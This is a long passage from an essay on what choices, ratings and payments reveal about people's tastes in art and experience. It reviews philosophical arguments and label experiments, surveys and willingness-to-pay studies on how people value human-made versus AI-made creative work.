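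An economist could reply that Ruth still prefers buying a durian to not buying one. Pettigrew agrees that Paul's challenge doesn't affect theories in which utilities merely represent how a person ranks her possible acts. Such a theory can describe and predict what Ruth buys, but an economist who adopts it can no longer claim that her purchases reveal how she values the taste.

### Choosing in order to find out

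Paul proposes that people can choose a new experience to discover what it is like. Ruth doesn't know how durian tastes, but she knows roughly how much satisfying her curiosity is worth to her. Kauppinen, in *What's So Great About Experience?*, objects that discovery isn't a good enough reason for major life choices, because much more important values are at stake. Discovery would be a strange reason to have a child, but it is a good reason to try a fruit or an unfamiliar kind of poem.

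Choices made to discover what an experience is like are easy to misread. Suppose Ruth values finding out what durian tastes like at 2, which raises the expected value of her first durian to 3.2. She buys it instead of a mango, which is worth 2 to her. On her next visit she has nothing left to discover, and durian is worth either 4 or −3 to her. Among people like her, 60% will buy it again and 40% will go back to mangoes. A model trained only on first purchases would recommend durian to all of them.

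Repeat purchases can correct a preference model, but they might not if the person wanted to discover something new. Suppose a reader picks an experimental poem because she has never read anything like it. A system that responds by sending her ten similar poems has mispredicted what she wants, even though it recorded her choice correctly.

Some experiences also change what people want. Suppose a man who likes plain verse is considering spending a year on difficult modernist poetry. By his present tastes, that year is worth 2 and a year of plain verse is worth 5. He knows that reading the modernists would make him love them, and that he would then value the year at 7. In such cases, Pettigrew takes a weighted sum of a person's present and future values. If the man gives his future values a weight of w and his present values a weight of 1 − w, the modernist year is worth 2 × (1 − w) + 7 × w,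 which is more than 5 only if w is above 0.6. Pettigrew doesn't think decision theory settles the right weight. Ignoring future values seems narrow-minded, but a person may reasonably give less weight to values he now finds repugnant.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that people construct their preferences through experience. They cite studies in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, most often when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. Preferences seem likely to be weak or uncertain when people first encounter a new kind of art, so a choice may help create the preference that an observer later infers from it.

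### Judging art at first hand

Some philosophers think other people's reports are even less useful for art than Paul thinks they are for durian. In *Art and Its Objects* (1980), Richard Wollheim gave the name "acquaintance principle" to the view that judgements of aesthetic value must rest on first-hand experience of the thing judged and, with few exceptions, can't be passed from one person to another. The idea goes back at least to Kant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* quotes his remark that if a man doesn't find a poem beautiful, a hundred voices praising it won't force his innermost agreement.

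Nanay, in *Acquaintance principle, imagination, and mental imagery*, asks why anyone reads reviews if nothing a film critic says can justify a judgement about a film. Other critics of the principle point to conceptual art, where the idea matters more than the look of the object, so a good description might be enough. A photograph or recording may also substitute for the original. Sauchelli, in *In Defence of the Acquaintance Principle in Aesthetics*, argues that the conceptual art cases do not refute a suitably qualified version of the principle. Tooming (2026) notes that philosophers still dispute what the principle means, including whether expert testimony can ever give someone aesthetic knowledge.

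Even a strict version of the principle allows recommendations. If sixty out of a hundred similar readers loved an elegy, that gives me a reason to read it, though it doesn't entitle me to call it beautiful. The film reviews can work the same way. So the principle is an objection to a system that predicts which poems people will like only if people treat its predictions as a substitute for reading the poems.

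In *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen explores why people shouldn't simply defer to experts about art. If they only wanted their aesthetic judgements to be correct, they should defer, but they also want to reach those judgements through their own efforts. Nguyen compares appreciating art to playing a game. A person doing a crossword tries to get the right answers, but she does it because she enjoys working them out, so she doesn't copy the solution from the back page. Similarly, people try to judge a painting correctly for the sake of the looking and thinking involved.

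In *Art as a Shelter from Science* (2023), Nguyen says that people could form aesthetic judgements from testimony, but have adopted social norms against it to protect an activity they cherish. *Autonomy and aesthetic valuing* objects that he misunderstands the value of aesthetic belief, and that his account conflicts with the restrictions on testimony it is supposed to explain. One can also accept that people want to appreciate things for themselves without thinking that they treat correct judgement as the goal of a game, since they may just want the experience, such as hearing a song.

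### A perfect prediction of taste

Suppose a program could perfectly predict a reader's final judgement of any poem, and it predicted that she would give a certain elegy 9 out of 10. If all she wanted was a correct judgement, she would not need to read the elegy. Hardly anyone would be satisfied with the rating alone, which supports Nguyen's view that much of what people want from art is the activity of engaging with it.

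The program could instead choose what she reads next without showing her its score. She would still read and judge the poems herself, and would waste less time on ones she dislikes. This would give most people most of what they want, but it would give less to someone who enjoys browsing a second-hand bookshop and would rather find good poems on their own.

Which judgement the program predicts also matters. Suppose a reader would eventually give two poems an 8. She would love the first immediately, but would give the second a 5 at first and raise it only after puzzling over it for a week. A program that predicts her first reaction will never send her the second poem. One that predicts her final verdict will treat the two as equally good, though the week of puzzling may matter a great deal to her. Her rating alone doesn't include that information, but a developer could ask her about the week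 as well as the poem.

### Values that don't fit on one scale

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more generally that preference is a "thin" concept, because it only ranks one option above another. Values such as beauty and humour are "thick", because calling something beautiful or funny describes it as well as praising it. A record that two people prefer poem A omits that one finds it funny and the other finds it honest, so it is little help in predicting what each would think of a new poem that is funny but insincere.

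They also argue that people sometimes can't rank their options on a single scale. In their example, a person must choose between staying in a democracy, where she risks severe poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without regarding them as equally good. They call this a preferential gap, and cite experiments as evidence that people have incomplete preferences.

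Researchers can distinguish a gap in someone's preferences from indifference by slightly improving one option. Suppose a reader picks a consoling elegy and a comic poem equally often when she has to choose between them. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the two poems equal scores. The poet then improves one line of the elegy, and she picks the new version over the old one 73% of the time, so its score is higher by 1. The formula now predicts that she will also pick the improved elegy over the comic poem 73% of the time. That prediction is sensible if she was indifferent. But if she couldn't compare consolation with wit, one better line probably won't help, and she may still pick each half the time, a pattern that no three scores can fit.

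Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest representing such preferences with several numbers. The elegy might score 7 for consolation and 1 for wit, the improved elegy 8 and 1, and the comic poem 1 and 7. The improved elegy beats the original, but neither version beats the comic poem on both values. They propose modelling decisions in three stages. A person evaluates the options by each value separately, combines these evaluations into a ranking where she can, and then acts on that ranking, even if it has gaps.

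The best defence of a single scale starts from the fact that people have to choose anyway. A reader who spends her one free evening on the elegy instead of the comic poem trades wit for consolation, even if she can't explain how. As with Afriat's shoppers, a utility function can represent her preferences if they meet certain consistency conditions. Consolation and wit don't have to be the same kind of thing for this to work, just as novels and petrol can both have prices.

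A single scale can also represent more than its critics sometimes suggest. Kanwal and Tran describe models that keep one ranking but expand the options to include such things as commitments and future selves. Similarly, a developer could represent what Nguyen describes by treating "reading the poem and making up my own mind" and "being told that I would like it" as different options and giving the first a higher score. Single scores are also more practical than a long list of comparisons, which, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge, takes up a lot of space and is little help with options that aren't on it.

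This is a strong defence of using single scores to forecast choices. It is weaker against preferential gaps, because one of the consistency conditions is that a person can rank every pair of options, which the critics deny. Having to choose between two poems doesn't prove that she can rank them, since she might pick the elegy by tossing a coin. If a developer then gives the elegy a slightly higher score and sends it to her every evening, he has made the decision for her, when he could have shown her both.

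## Experiments that change only the label

The worked example with the poems assumed that human authorship adds 2 to a poem's value. To find out how much human authorship matters to real people, researchers use label experiments. They randomly assign people to groups, show every group the same work, and tell each group something different about its origin. Because the groups should be alike on average, any difference in ratings too large to be chance comes from the label.

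### Copies and expensive wine

In *Art and Authenticity* (2012), Newman and Bloom asked people to imagine that someone had duplicated an object, such as a painting or a piece of furniture. People valued an original painting more than a perfect duplicate. Newman and Bloom attributed this to beliefs that the original is a unique creative act and that the artist has touched it. Touch can't matter much for poems, since readers rarely see the manuscript. But someone who values the creative act may think a machine-written poem lacks one, even if its words are original.

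These scenarios were hypothetical, so the answers don't show whether a copy gives less pleasure to look at. In *Marketing Actions Can Modulate Neural Representations of Experienced Pleasantness* (2008), Plassmann, O'Doherty and colleagues tested experienced pleasure more directly by having twenty people sip wine in a brain scanner. The researchers said there were five wines at different prices but served only three, and they labeled one $90 wine as $90 on some tastings and $10 on others. People said they enjoyed the same wine more at the higher price. Activity was also higher in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the brain above the eyes that tends to be more active when people report more pleasure. The areas that first process taste showed no such difference.

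If the drinkers had only been reluctant to criticise an expensive wine, their brain activity would probably not have changed. The price therefore seems to have affected their experience of the wine as well as what they reported. The evidence is not conclusive, because the same brain region also responds when people judge what something is worth, and only twenty people took part. If this interpretation is right, a model based only on the wine's chemistry would leave out part of what made it pleasant to drink.

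Experiments with AI labels have mostly relied on ratings. In *Assessing Emotion and Sensitivity of AI Artwork* (2022), two groups heard the same music, and those who believed an AI had composed it reported less emotion and rated it lower. *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (2023) found that an AI label lowered people's ratings of a picture's skill and monetary value more than their ratings of its complexity or emotional intensity. The effect was also considerably weaker when people didn't have to compare human and AI work directly. This suggests that some of the effect arises when people judge the picture, and that the picture may look much the same to them under either label.

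### Stories said to involve AI

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence on creative writing, with 16 experiments and 27,491 participants. The researchers preregistered the experiments, recording their plans before collecting data. In a typical experiment, each participant read a short text by ChatGPT. The researchers told some participants that an AI model had written it and others that "a participant in a prior study" had. Participants then rated the text, for example on how much they enjoyed it.

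Readers rated creative writing lower when they believed that AI was involved. Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, an announcement from Berg's own business school, reports an average drop of 6.2%. In one experiment with 3,590 readers, the AI label lowered the average rating from 5.68 to 5.28 (7%) among those judging the text as art, and from 5.79 to 5.34 (8%) among those judging its objective quality and coherence.

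*The authenticity penalty*, a trade article about the research, also gives the average effect as a Cohen's d of 0.24, so the gap between the two groups is about a quarter of the typical spread of ratings within a group. If we pick one reader from each group at random, the reader who was told "human" will give the higher rating about 57% of the time. The label accounts for only about 1.4% of the variation in ratings, so a model that ignored it would predict individual ratings almost as well as one that included it. High accuracy would therefore be poor evidence that a model had captured what readers think about authorship.

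A small average can also hide large reactions. If the AI label lowers a story's average rating by 0.4 points, perhaps every reader deducts 0.4, or perhaps one in five deducts 2 and the rest deduct nothing. The spread of ratings would stay the same in the first case and grow in the second. In the experiment with 3,590 readers, the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was about 1.2 with the human label and 1.4 with the AI label, which is about the increase the second case would produce. This is only a hint that readers differ, since ratings near the top of the scale have less room to vary, but it is a reason not to apply the average penalty to everybody.

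Raj and his co-authors tried to remove the penalty by using stories about aliens and robots, giving the AI a name and a face, and showing readers articles about its emotional abilities. None of these changes reliably reduced it. The researchers also showed 1,572 readers prize-winning stories written by people. Telling readers that an AI had written the stories lowered ratings by 0.39, and telling them that a person had written the stories using AI lowered ratings by the same amount.

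These results are better evidence that the penalty exists than that nothing can shrink it. In the article experiment, the penalty was about 0.43 among readers who had just read about AI's emotional abilities. The standard error on a change in the penalty was about 0.19, so an article that halved the penalty would have produced a statistically significant result only about one time in five.

In *Art-ificial Intelligence* (2023), an early version of the research, Raj, Berg and Seamans found a penalty for emotional poems in the first person but no meaningful effect for short stories. They suggested that people object to AI when the content seems distinctly human. Later experiments found the penalty for stories too, and no consistent difference between first-person and third-person writing.

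In one experiment, 864 readers could give up a $0.10 bonus to read another text. The AI label had no significant effect on how many did so. This suggests that a lower rating doesn't always lead to a different choice, though the stake was tiny and this was a single experiment.

### Authenticity and effort

To find out why the label mattered, the researchers asked readers in eight experiments how authentic the writing seemed. They then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the label's effect ran through perceived authenticity. *The authenticity penalty* reports that the AI label lowered ratings by 0.327 points in total, and that 0.292 of this ran through authenticity. The second figure comes from multiplying the drop in perceived authenticity caused by the label, about 0.48 points, by the 0.61-point higher rating that went with each additional point of authenticity.

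This doesn't prove that a loss of authenticity caused the lower ratings, because the researchers randomized only the label, not how authentic the stories seemed. A reader who disliked a story for some other reason might also call it inauthentic. Readers may also take "authentic" to mean something close to "written by a person", in which case the analysis partly restates the label effect.

In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) examined a more concrete belief, how long a story took to write. They had Claude, another AI model, write two stories of about 200 words. Each participant read one, with a line naming a human author, a line naming Claude, or no author line. On average, readers guessed that the story took 148 minutes to write with the human label, 75 with no label, and 6 with the AI label. The study used a type of average that limits the influence of very large guesses. The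 result for unlabeled stories suggests that many readers assume a person wrote a story unless told otherwise.

Yet the labels had no statistically reliable effect on ratings for creativity, enjoyment, originality or willingness to recommend the story. This may not conflict with the 16 experiments, because the study was much smaller. Its analysis included 254 people, of whom 77 saw the human label and 83 the AI label. Across the four questions, the average rating was 4.72 with the human label and 4.52 with the AI label, a drop of about 4%. The data are compatible with anything from a drop of 0.64 to a rise of 0.24, which includes the average drop of 0.33 in the experiments that measured authenticity.

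A study with 80 readers per group would detect an effect of d = 0.24 only about a third of the time, and would need roughly 270 per group to detect it 80% of the time. Todasco and Cesare acknowledge that they could reliably detect only medium-sized effects, and that their results are also consistent with no penalty. Adding their results to those of the larger experiments changes the estimate very little.

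People who thought a story had taken longer to write enjoyed it more, including those who saw the AI label. Readers may reward effort, or they may infer effort when they like a story. Todasco and Cesare also found that readers with a low opinion of AI preferred to recommend the story with the human label, while those with a high opinion showed no such difference. Raj and his co-authors, by contrast, found no consistent differences by demographic group or familiarity with AI tools. Attitudes towards AI may predict the label's effect better than familiarity does, since someone can use ChatGPT every day and still not want to read poems written by AI.

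### Guessing who made a picture

People often see art without a trustworthy label and guess who made it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied these guesses in *Beauty Is Human*, using an online test from the blog Astral Codex Ten. In the test, 11,123 people saw 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, judged which ones a human had made, and named their favourite. The median score was 60%, a little better than chance.

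People judged their own favourite picture to be human-made 76.6% of the time, while other people judged the same pictures human-made 54.6% of the time. Among people whose favourite was the AI-made picture *Paris Scene*, 96% thought it was human-made, compared with 83% of everyone else. After Chen and colleagues adjusted for how human each picture looked to people in general and how often each person answered "human", people were still 22.1 percentage points more likely to call a picture human if it was their favourite.

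People who took the test also gave their opinion of AI art. Among those who disliked it most, 47% chose an AI-made favourite, compared with 60% of those who liked it most. But those who disliked it most were more likely to think that a human had made their AI-made favourite (80% against 56%). These differences nearly cancel out, so in every opinion group, between 33.5% and 40.8% of people chose an AI-made favourite that they believed a human had made.

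The critics of AI art who picked it made choices consistent with what they say, because they chose under a false belief, as Sam did with the wasabi. A person who wants human art and picks what she thinks is human art has acted on her preference, even though someone who saw only her choice would conclude that she likes AI art.

Chen and colleagues describe four ways that liking a picture could be connected to thinking a person made it. People may enjoy a picture more because they think a person made it, as label experiments suggest. They may instead take being moved by a picture as evidence that a person made it. Something else about the picture, such as a sense of intention, may make people both like it and think it is human-made. Or people may just want their two answers to be consistent.

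The link was about 22 points both for AI-made pictures and among people who had never seen any of the pictures before. It should have disappeared in both cases if people simply loved famous paintings and knew who had painted them. The link was stronger among people who disliked AI art (24.8 points) than among those who liked it most (16.6 points). We would expect this if believing in a human maker increases enjoyment, because the belief should matter more to people who care whether a human made the picture. But 16.6 points is still a large link for people who like AI art, which fits better with people using their enjoyment as evidence of a human maker.

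The order of the questions doesn't show whether liking a work leads people to think a human made it or the reverse. People named their favourite after judging all the pictures, so they could have picked it from among those they had already called human. Chen and colleagues therefore reanalysed an experiment by Porter and Machery in which people rated each poem before guessing its author. But a reader can suspect a machine before she rates the poem, and the suspicion can affect her rating. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to change how much people enjoyed a work without changing the work. For example, they could put people in a good mood and then remind some of them where the mood came from. If people treat their pleasure as evidence of a human author, the reminder should weaken the link between enjoying a work and thinking a human made it.

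The direction of causation matters to a developer who trains a model on blind comparisons and wants to correct for people's guesses about authorship. If people guess "human" because they like a work, this correction would remove some of the quality the developer wants to measure.

### Poems by Chaucer and ChatGPT

Porter and Machery's experiment allows a comparison between the effect of an authorship label and the effect of differences in the poems themselves. Participants read five poems by human poets, including Chaucer, Shakespeare and Dickinson, and five that ChatGPT 3.5 had written in the style of other poets. One group saw a poet's name on every poem, another was told that an AI program had written all of them, and a third was told nothing about authorship.

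The 230 people in the third group rated the AI poems at 5.30 out of 7 and the human poems at 4.18. They judged the AI poems to be human slightly more often, at 61% compared with 55%. For each extra point a reader gave a poem, the chance that they called it human was 11.5 percentage points higher. This was true of both kinds of poem, even though a high rating among these ten poems made it more likely that a machine had written the poem.

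Telling people that named poets had written the poems raised ratings by 0.81 compared with telling them that an AI had. When readers were told nothing about authorship, the AI poems led by 1.12. If labels affect all poems equally, honest labels would shrink this lead to about 0.31 but not reverse it, unlike in the invented example of poems A and B, where the label outweighed the quality gap. The 0.81 probably overstates the value of human authorship, since readers who saw a name like Shakespeare's also knew the poet was famous. The AI poems' lead may reflect how hard Chaucer is to read as much as the quality of machine poetry.

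### Comfort from a machine

The text and the label also have separate effects when people receive words of comfort. In *AI Can Help People Feel Heard, but an AI Label Diminishes This Impact* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak separately varied whether a human or an AI wrote the reply to someone's problem and which of the two the recipient thought had written it. Recipients felt more heard when the reply came from an AI, but believing that it did made them feel less heard.

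Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) followed this up in *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy*, with nine studies and 6,282 participants. An AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told some people that a human had. Those people found the replies more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive and fewer negative feelings. Participants who suspected that the "human" had used AI also gave lower ratings. The label mattered most for replies that expressed shared feeling or care.

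These self-reports suggest that the label changes how it feels to receive comfort, just as the price seems to have changed how it felt to drink the wine. They don't show how people feel a week later. They also don't show that people care only about what they believe, because a false human label works as well on Ben as on Ana, as long as they believe it.

### Bias or preference

*Assessing Emotion and Sensitivity of AI Artwork* treats the label effect as a cognitive bias, a kind of irrational thinking that affects most people in similar circumstances. On this view, developers should remove the effect from their data. The legal scholar Noti-Victor assumes instead that authorship is a legitimate thing to care about. His *Regulating Hidden AI Authorship* asks whether undisclosed AI work deceives consumers. According to The Regulatory Review's summary in *Uncovering Hidden AI in Commercial Artwork*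 (2026), he argues that people can't make an informed decision about a work if it passes as human-made when it isn't.

One way to test these views is to look at what people were judging. Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* describes an experiment in which people rated identical advertising slogans as less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-written. Shoppers who see a slogan on a poster aren't told who wrote it, so the label can't affect how well it persuades them. If the raters were predicting the slogan's effect on shoppers, they made a mistake. Readers who judged a story less coherent because of an AI label also made a mistake. But a reader who says she enjoyed a story less isn't making a prediction that could turn out false.

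People might instead use authorship only as a sign of quality, which would be reasonable when choosing a book they haven't read, but two results together count somewhat against this. The penalty appeared in ratings people gave after reading, when they could judge the text for themselves and the label should have mattered less. It also showed no clear sign of shrinking when they read about AI's abilities, though that experiment could easily have missed a change. These results don't rule the explanation out, because people who are unsure of their own judgement may still rely on a label, as the wine drinkers seem to have relied on the price.

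The case for treating the label's effect as a preference is strongest for emotional support. "I know how you feel" means more from someone who has felt something similar, so a recipient who learns that a machine wrote it has learned something relevant. Rubin and colleagues found that the label mattered most for shared feeling and care, which fits this explanation. A general prejudice against machines would presumably have lowered ratings for practical advice by about as much. However, a narrower prejudice, that machines are bad at writing about feelings, could produce the same pattern.

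Effort is harder to classify. A reader who thinks that an AI wrote a story in six minutes may well be right. If she values stories partly as the product of someone's work, as people value a hand-knitted jumper, then her lower rating expresses a preference. If she instead assumes that a story written in six minutes must be bad, she is ignoring the story itself.

An average label effect probably mixes all of these, and the ratings alone can't separate them. It would help to ask readers whether they endorse the label's influence on their ratings, but Raj and his co-authors' readers typically saw one text with one label, so they had no second judgement to compare with their first. Until someone has asked, a developer has good grounds to ignore the label when training a system to predict which slogan will sell more soap, but much weaker grounds when the system writes condolences, because the recipient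 may want to know that a person was thinking of her.

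## Surveys and willingness to pay for human-made work

To find out how much people would give up for human-made work, researchers have to charge them for it. A reader who rates a story lower because an AI wrote it gives up nothing, and neither does someone who tells a pollster that she dislikes AI music.

### What people say about AI-made work

For one of the largest surveys, the music streaming service Deezer (2025) commissioned the polling company Ipsos to question 9,000 adults in eight countries between 6 and 10 October 2025. Eighty percent agreed that fully AI-generated music should be clearly labeled for listeners. Among the 6,791 respondents who stream music, 73% wanted to know when a service recommends such music, 45% wanted to filter it out, and 40% said they would skip it without listening.

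People can want AI-generated music to be labelled without wanting to avoid it. In Deezer's survey, 66% of people who stream music said they would listen to fully AI-generated music at least once, out of curiosity, and 40% said they would skip it. These figures add up to 106%, so at least 6% said both. Deezer has a commercial interest in the answers, since it advertises its tagging of AI music and has applied for patents on ways to detect it.

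The survey included a listening test, which 97% of people failed. TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025) describes the three rock samples they heard. AI software generated two, and the third came from a 1970 album by the band Juicy Lucy. If passing meant judging all three correctly, someone guessing at random would pass 12.5% of the time. Only 3% passed, so these tracks probably misled people, and the result is weak evidence of how well people judge music in general.

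In June 2025, Pew Research Center asked 5,023 US adults to imagine seeing "a painting you really like" and later finding out that AI made it. They could say they would like it more, like it less or not change their view. Pew asked about seven such situations. According to Voronoi, a site that publishes charts, 38% would like music less after learning that AI made it, and 71% would like a political candidate less for having used AI to write a speech.

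Scientific American's *People Want AI To Help Artists, Not Be The Artist* reports a harsher response to a different question. People named their favourite work of art, such as *The Starry Night* or *Hamilton*, and then imagined learning that AI had generated it with no humans involved. More than 62% said they would like it less, and 32% said their feelings wouldn't change. The two surveys used different samples and asked people to imagine losing different things. A favourite painting often comes with years of attachment and a story about the painter, unlike a song someone has just heard. Both surveys also asked people to predict their own reactions, which they may do badly.

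Attitudes to AI music seem to have worsened during 2025. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reports that the research company Luminate found net interest fell from −13% in May to −20% in November. A negative figure means more people feel uncomfortable than comfortable, and about a third felt indifferent. Luminate's *AI & Media* (2026) finds that US audiences are most uncomfortable when AI generates something entirely or replaces a human performer. Ipsos' *People still largely prefer humans to create content, not AI* finds that about three in four people want humans to create news and entertainment, and two in three want humans to create art.

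People also want disclosure for fairly minor uses of AI. YouGov polled 2,014 British adults in February 2026, and 60% thought journalists should disclose using AI to generate ideas for articles. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), only 25% of 1,082 US adults thought they could always or usually distinguish AI text from human text. Most people therefore have a reason to want labels, however they plan to use them.

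### Why people overstate what they would pay

Sultana, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Struggle Premium*, asked 70 people, mostly students, whether they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI work. About 73% said yes, but with so few people, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. Nobody had to pay, and the question mentioned no amount, so someone willing to pay an extra cent and someone willing to pay double would both have said yes.

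Hypothetical bias is the tendency to say you would pay more than you actually would. *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?* (List and Gallet, 2001) combined 29 experimental studies and found that people overstated their preferences by a factor of about 3. On that estimate, someone who says she would pay $30 for a print would pay about $10. The bias varied with how researchers asked the question and whether the good was public, like a nature reserve, or private.

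Later estimates are lower. *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) found a median ratio of 1.35 across 83 comparisons, with a few very high ratios, which can raise an average a lot. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) examined 77 studies and found an average overstatement of 21%. The overstatement was larger for expensive products and for specialty goods, which people go to some trouble to find, and original art is often both.

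Schmidt and Bijmolt also compared asking people directly what they would pay with an indirect method. In the indirect method, people choose among imaginary products with different features and prices, and researchers work out the value of each feature from the choices. This method overestimated what people would pay by about 10 percentage points more than direct questions did, although many marketing experts trust it more because it resembles shopping.

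Hypothetical bias is most misleading when it affects human-made and AI-made work differently. Suppose a collector would really pay $100 for a person's painting and $80 for an AI's. If he overstates both by 21%, he says $121 and $96.80, which is still a 25% premium for the person's painting. But suppose he would really pay $80 for either, and overstates only the amount for the person's painting by 21% because supporting artists sounds admirable. He then says $96.80 and $80, and the survey records a premium that doesn't exist.

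### Making honesty the best answer

People who are charged whatever they say they would pay have a reason to name a low price. Economists therefore use incentive-compatible payment rules, under which people do best by stating their true value. Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published a common one in 1964. A person states the most she would pay, and the researcher then draws a price at random. She buys at that price if it is no higher than her stated maximum, and otherwise buys nothing. Her answer affects whether she buys but not the price, so she has no reason to understate her value.

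Suppose playing a game is worth $0.40 to her. The table shows what she gains or loses at four possible prices, depending on what she says.

| Price drawn | She says $0.20 | She says $0.40 (the truth) | She says $0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | gains $0.30 | gains $0.30 | gains $0.30 |
| $0.30 | doesn't buy | gains $0.10 | gains $0.10 |
| $0.50 | doesn't buy | doesn't buy | loses $0.10 |
| $0.70 | doesn't buy | doesn't buy | doesn't buy |

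If a buyer values an item at $0.40 but says $0.20, she misses a bargain when the price is $0.30. If she says $0.60, she has to pay more than the item is worth to her when the price is $0.50. When every price from $0 to $1 is equally likely, she gains 8 cents on average by telling the truth and 6 cents by giving either false value.

However, misstating her value by 10 cents costs her only half a cent on average, so she has a reason to be honest but little reason to think hard about the exact figure.

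### Computer games designed by people and by AI

In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) used this rule to sell computer games. Their three studies involved 1,025 people in the United States and more than 1,600 games. In Study 1, 296 people each designed three games. They started with a plain black-and-white game, such as one resembling Tetris, and sent an AI coding agent three rounds of requests for changes, testing the game between rounds. For the AI-designed games, a language model wrote a single request without testing anything, and the same coding agent carried it out.

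The designers then acted as customers. Each tried another participant's game and the plain game it was based on, then stated the most they would pay to play the new version instead of the plain one for at least a minute. On average, they were willing to pay $0.47 for AI-designed games and $0.37 for human-designed ones. Study 2 recruited 180 professionals, including game developers and graphic designers. In Study 3, 549 new customers also valued the professionals' games less than the AI's.

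Both groups of designers had expected to beat the AI, the amateurs by 9 cents and the professionals by 17, but they changed their minds once they read the AI's idea. The customers in Study 3 rated the AI's games as more fun, more polished and more creative. A rating one standard deviation higher was associated with an extra 11.8 cents in willingness to pay for creativity and 14.9 cents for fun. Conlon and Schwardmann analysed each rating separately, so these figures don't show whether people would pay more for creativity itself or for the fun that came with it.

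Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether people would pay for human design itself by telling only some customers who had designed each game. Across the studies, customers valued AI-designed games 6.8 cents more than human-designed ones when they didn't know the designer and 6.0 cents more when they did. The difference between these two figures could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.79).

These figures give an estimate of h, the value of human authorship in the worked example with the poems. Customers who saw no label in Study 3 gave AI-designed games a 59.3% chance of having a human designer and human-designed games a 58.2% chance, so their guesses barely affected the AI's lead. With labels, customers knew which games had human designers, so that lead should have shrunk by about h. It shrank by 0.8 cents, on games worth roughly 40 cents. The reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval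 for h from about −5 to +7 cents.

Study 1 alone is more compatible with a preference for human-made work. The AI's lead was 11.8 cents without labels and 7.5 cents with them, though chance could also explain that difference (p = 0.33).

In Study 3, Conlon and Schwardmann also told one group of customers that the human designer would receive a bonus equal to the amount they stated. A customer who overstated her value by 10 cents would give the designer an extra 10 cents, at an average cost to herself of half a cent. Yet this group showed no significantly greater preference for human-designed games than a group whose statements didn't affect the designer's pay. This counts against customers having a strong wish to support human designers, although the estimates for separate groups are less precise.

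The result is about a person's part in the design, because the coding agent wrote the code for every game. The labels compared a person working with an AI to an AI working alone. Raj and his co-authors found that readers penalised stories equally under those two descriptions. Customers with the same attitude would have shown no preference here, even if they would pay more for a game a person made without AI.

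Other features of the experiment limit how far its results apply. People played for about a minute, designers worked for minutes instead of weeks, and nobody could pay more than $1. Players may see a falling-blocks game as a pastime, while a poem or a portrait often has personal meaning. Conlon and Schwardmann say it is less clear how far their results extend to music or books, and that people might respond more to a designer they felt they knew.

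### Paying for the origin of coffee

Shoppers sometimes respond to where a product came from when they spend their own money. Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira, in *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, ran two experiments in 26 American grocery stores in 2008 and 2009. They chose two coffees that already had Fair Trade certification, which guarantees farmers a minimum price. For four weeks a store's bins carried a Fair Trade label, and for another four weeks they carried a label of the same size and colour with only the brand name. The order was random. Sales were almost 10% higher with the Fair Trade label.

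The second experiment raised both prices by $1 a pound, with a label linking the increase to Fair Trade. Sales of the more expensive coffee stayed fairly steady when its price rose from $11.99 to $12.99. Sales of the cheaper one fell by 30% when its price rose from $10.99 to $11.99, as shoppers switched to cheaper coffees without the label.

In an earlier survey that Hainmueller and colleagues cite, more than half of coffee buyers said they would pay at least a dollar a pound extra for Fair Trade. The experiments don't strictly refute this, since most sales continued after the price increase. But people who already bought these coffees may have cared more about farmers than other shoppers did, or liked the taste. If half of all shoppers had valued certification at a dollar, adding the label without raising the price would probably have increased sales by much more than 10%.

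Hainmueller and Hiscox found a similar division in 111 Banana Republic factory stores. Labels about fair labour standards raised sales of a more expensive women's item by 14% but had no discernible effect on sales of cheaper items. In both cases, a preference about origin showed up in only some purchases, so an average over all products would describe few of them well.

Hainmueller and colleagues call fair trade a "credence" attribute because buyers can't check it, even by drinking the coffee. Human authorship is also a credence attribute of most poems and songs, so buyers need a label they can trust. But fair trade coffee is only a partial guide to what people would pay for human-made work. Its buyers may want to help poor farmers, and someone with that motive might buy a poem to support a struggling poet without caring how it was written. The experiments also can't distinguish buyers who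 want to help from those who want to believe they have helped.

### AI music and books on the market

Deezer reported in November 2025 that it received over 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, about a third of all new music on the service. These tracks accounted for only about 0.5% of streams, and up to 70% of those streams were fraudulent. Most listeners never had the chance to choose these tracks because Deezer leaves them out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, so the low share of streams is not proof that listeners rejected the music.

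AI music can attract an audience. Singh (2025), in *Are you listening to bots?*, reports that The Velvet Sundown, an AI band, gained about a million monthly listeners on Spotify before people found out that its music was AI-generated. According to DW, "Walk My Walk", an entirely AI-made song by Breaking Rust, reached number one on a Billboard country chart for digital songs in November 2025. These figures don't show how many listeners would have stayed away if they had known the music was AI-generated, or how many knew and didn't mind.

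In Deezer's survey, 58% of people who stream music believed their service had never recommended fully AI-generated music to them, and another 25% weren't sure. Some of them may be listening to AI music they would rather avoid, just as some critics of AI art chose AI-made pictures.

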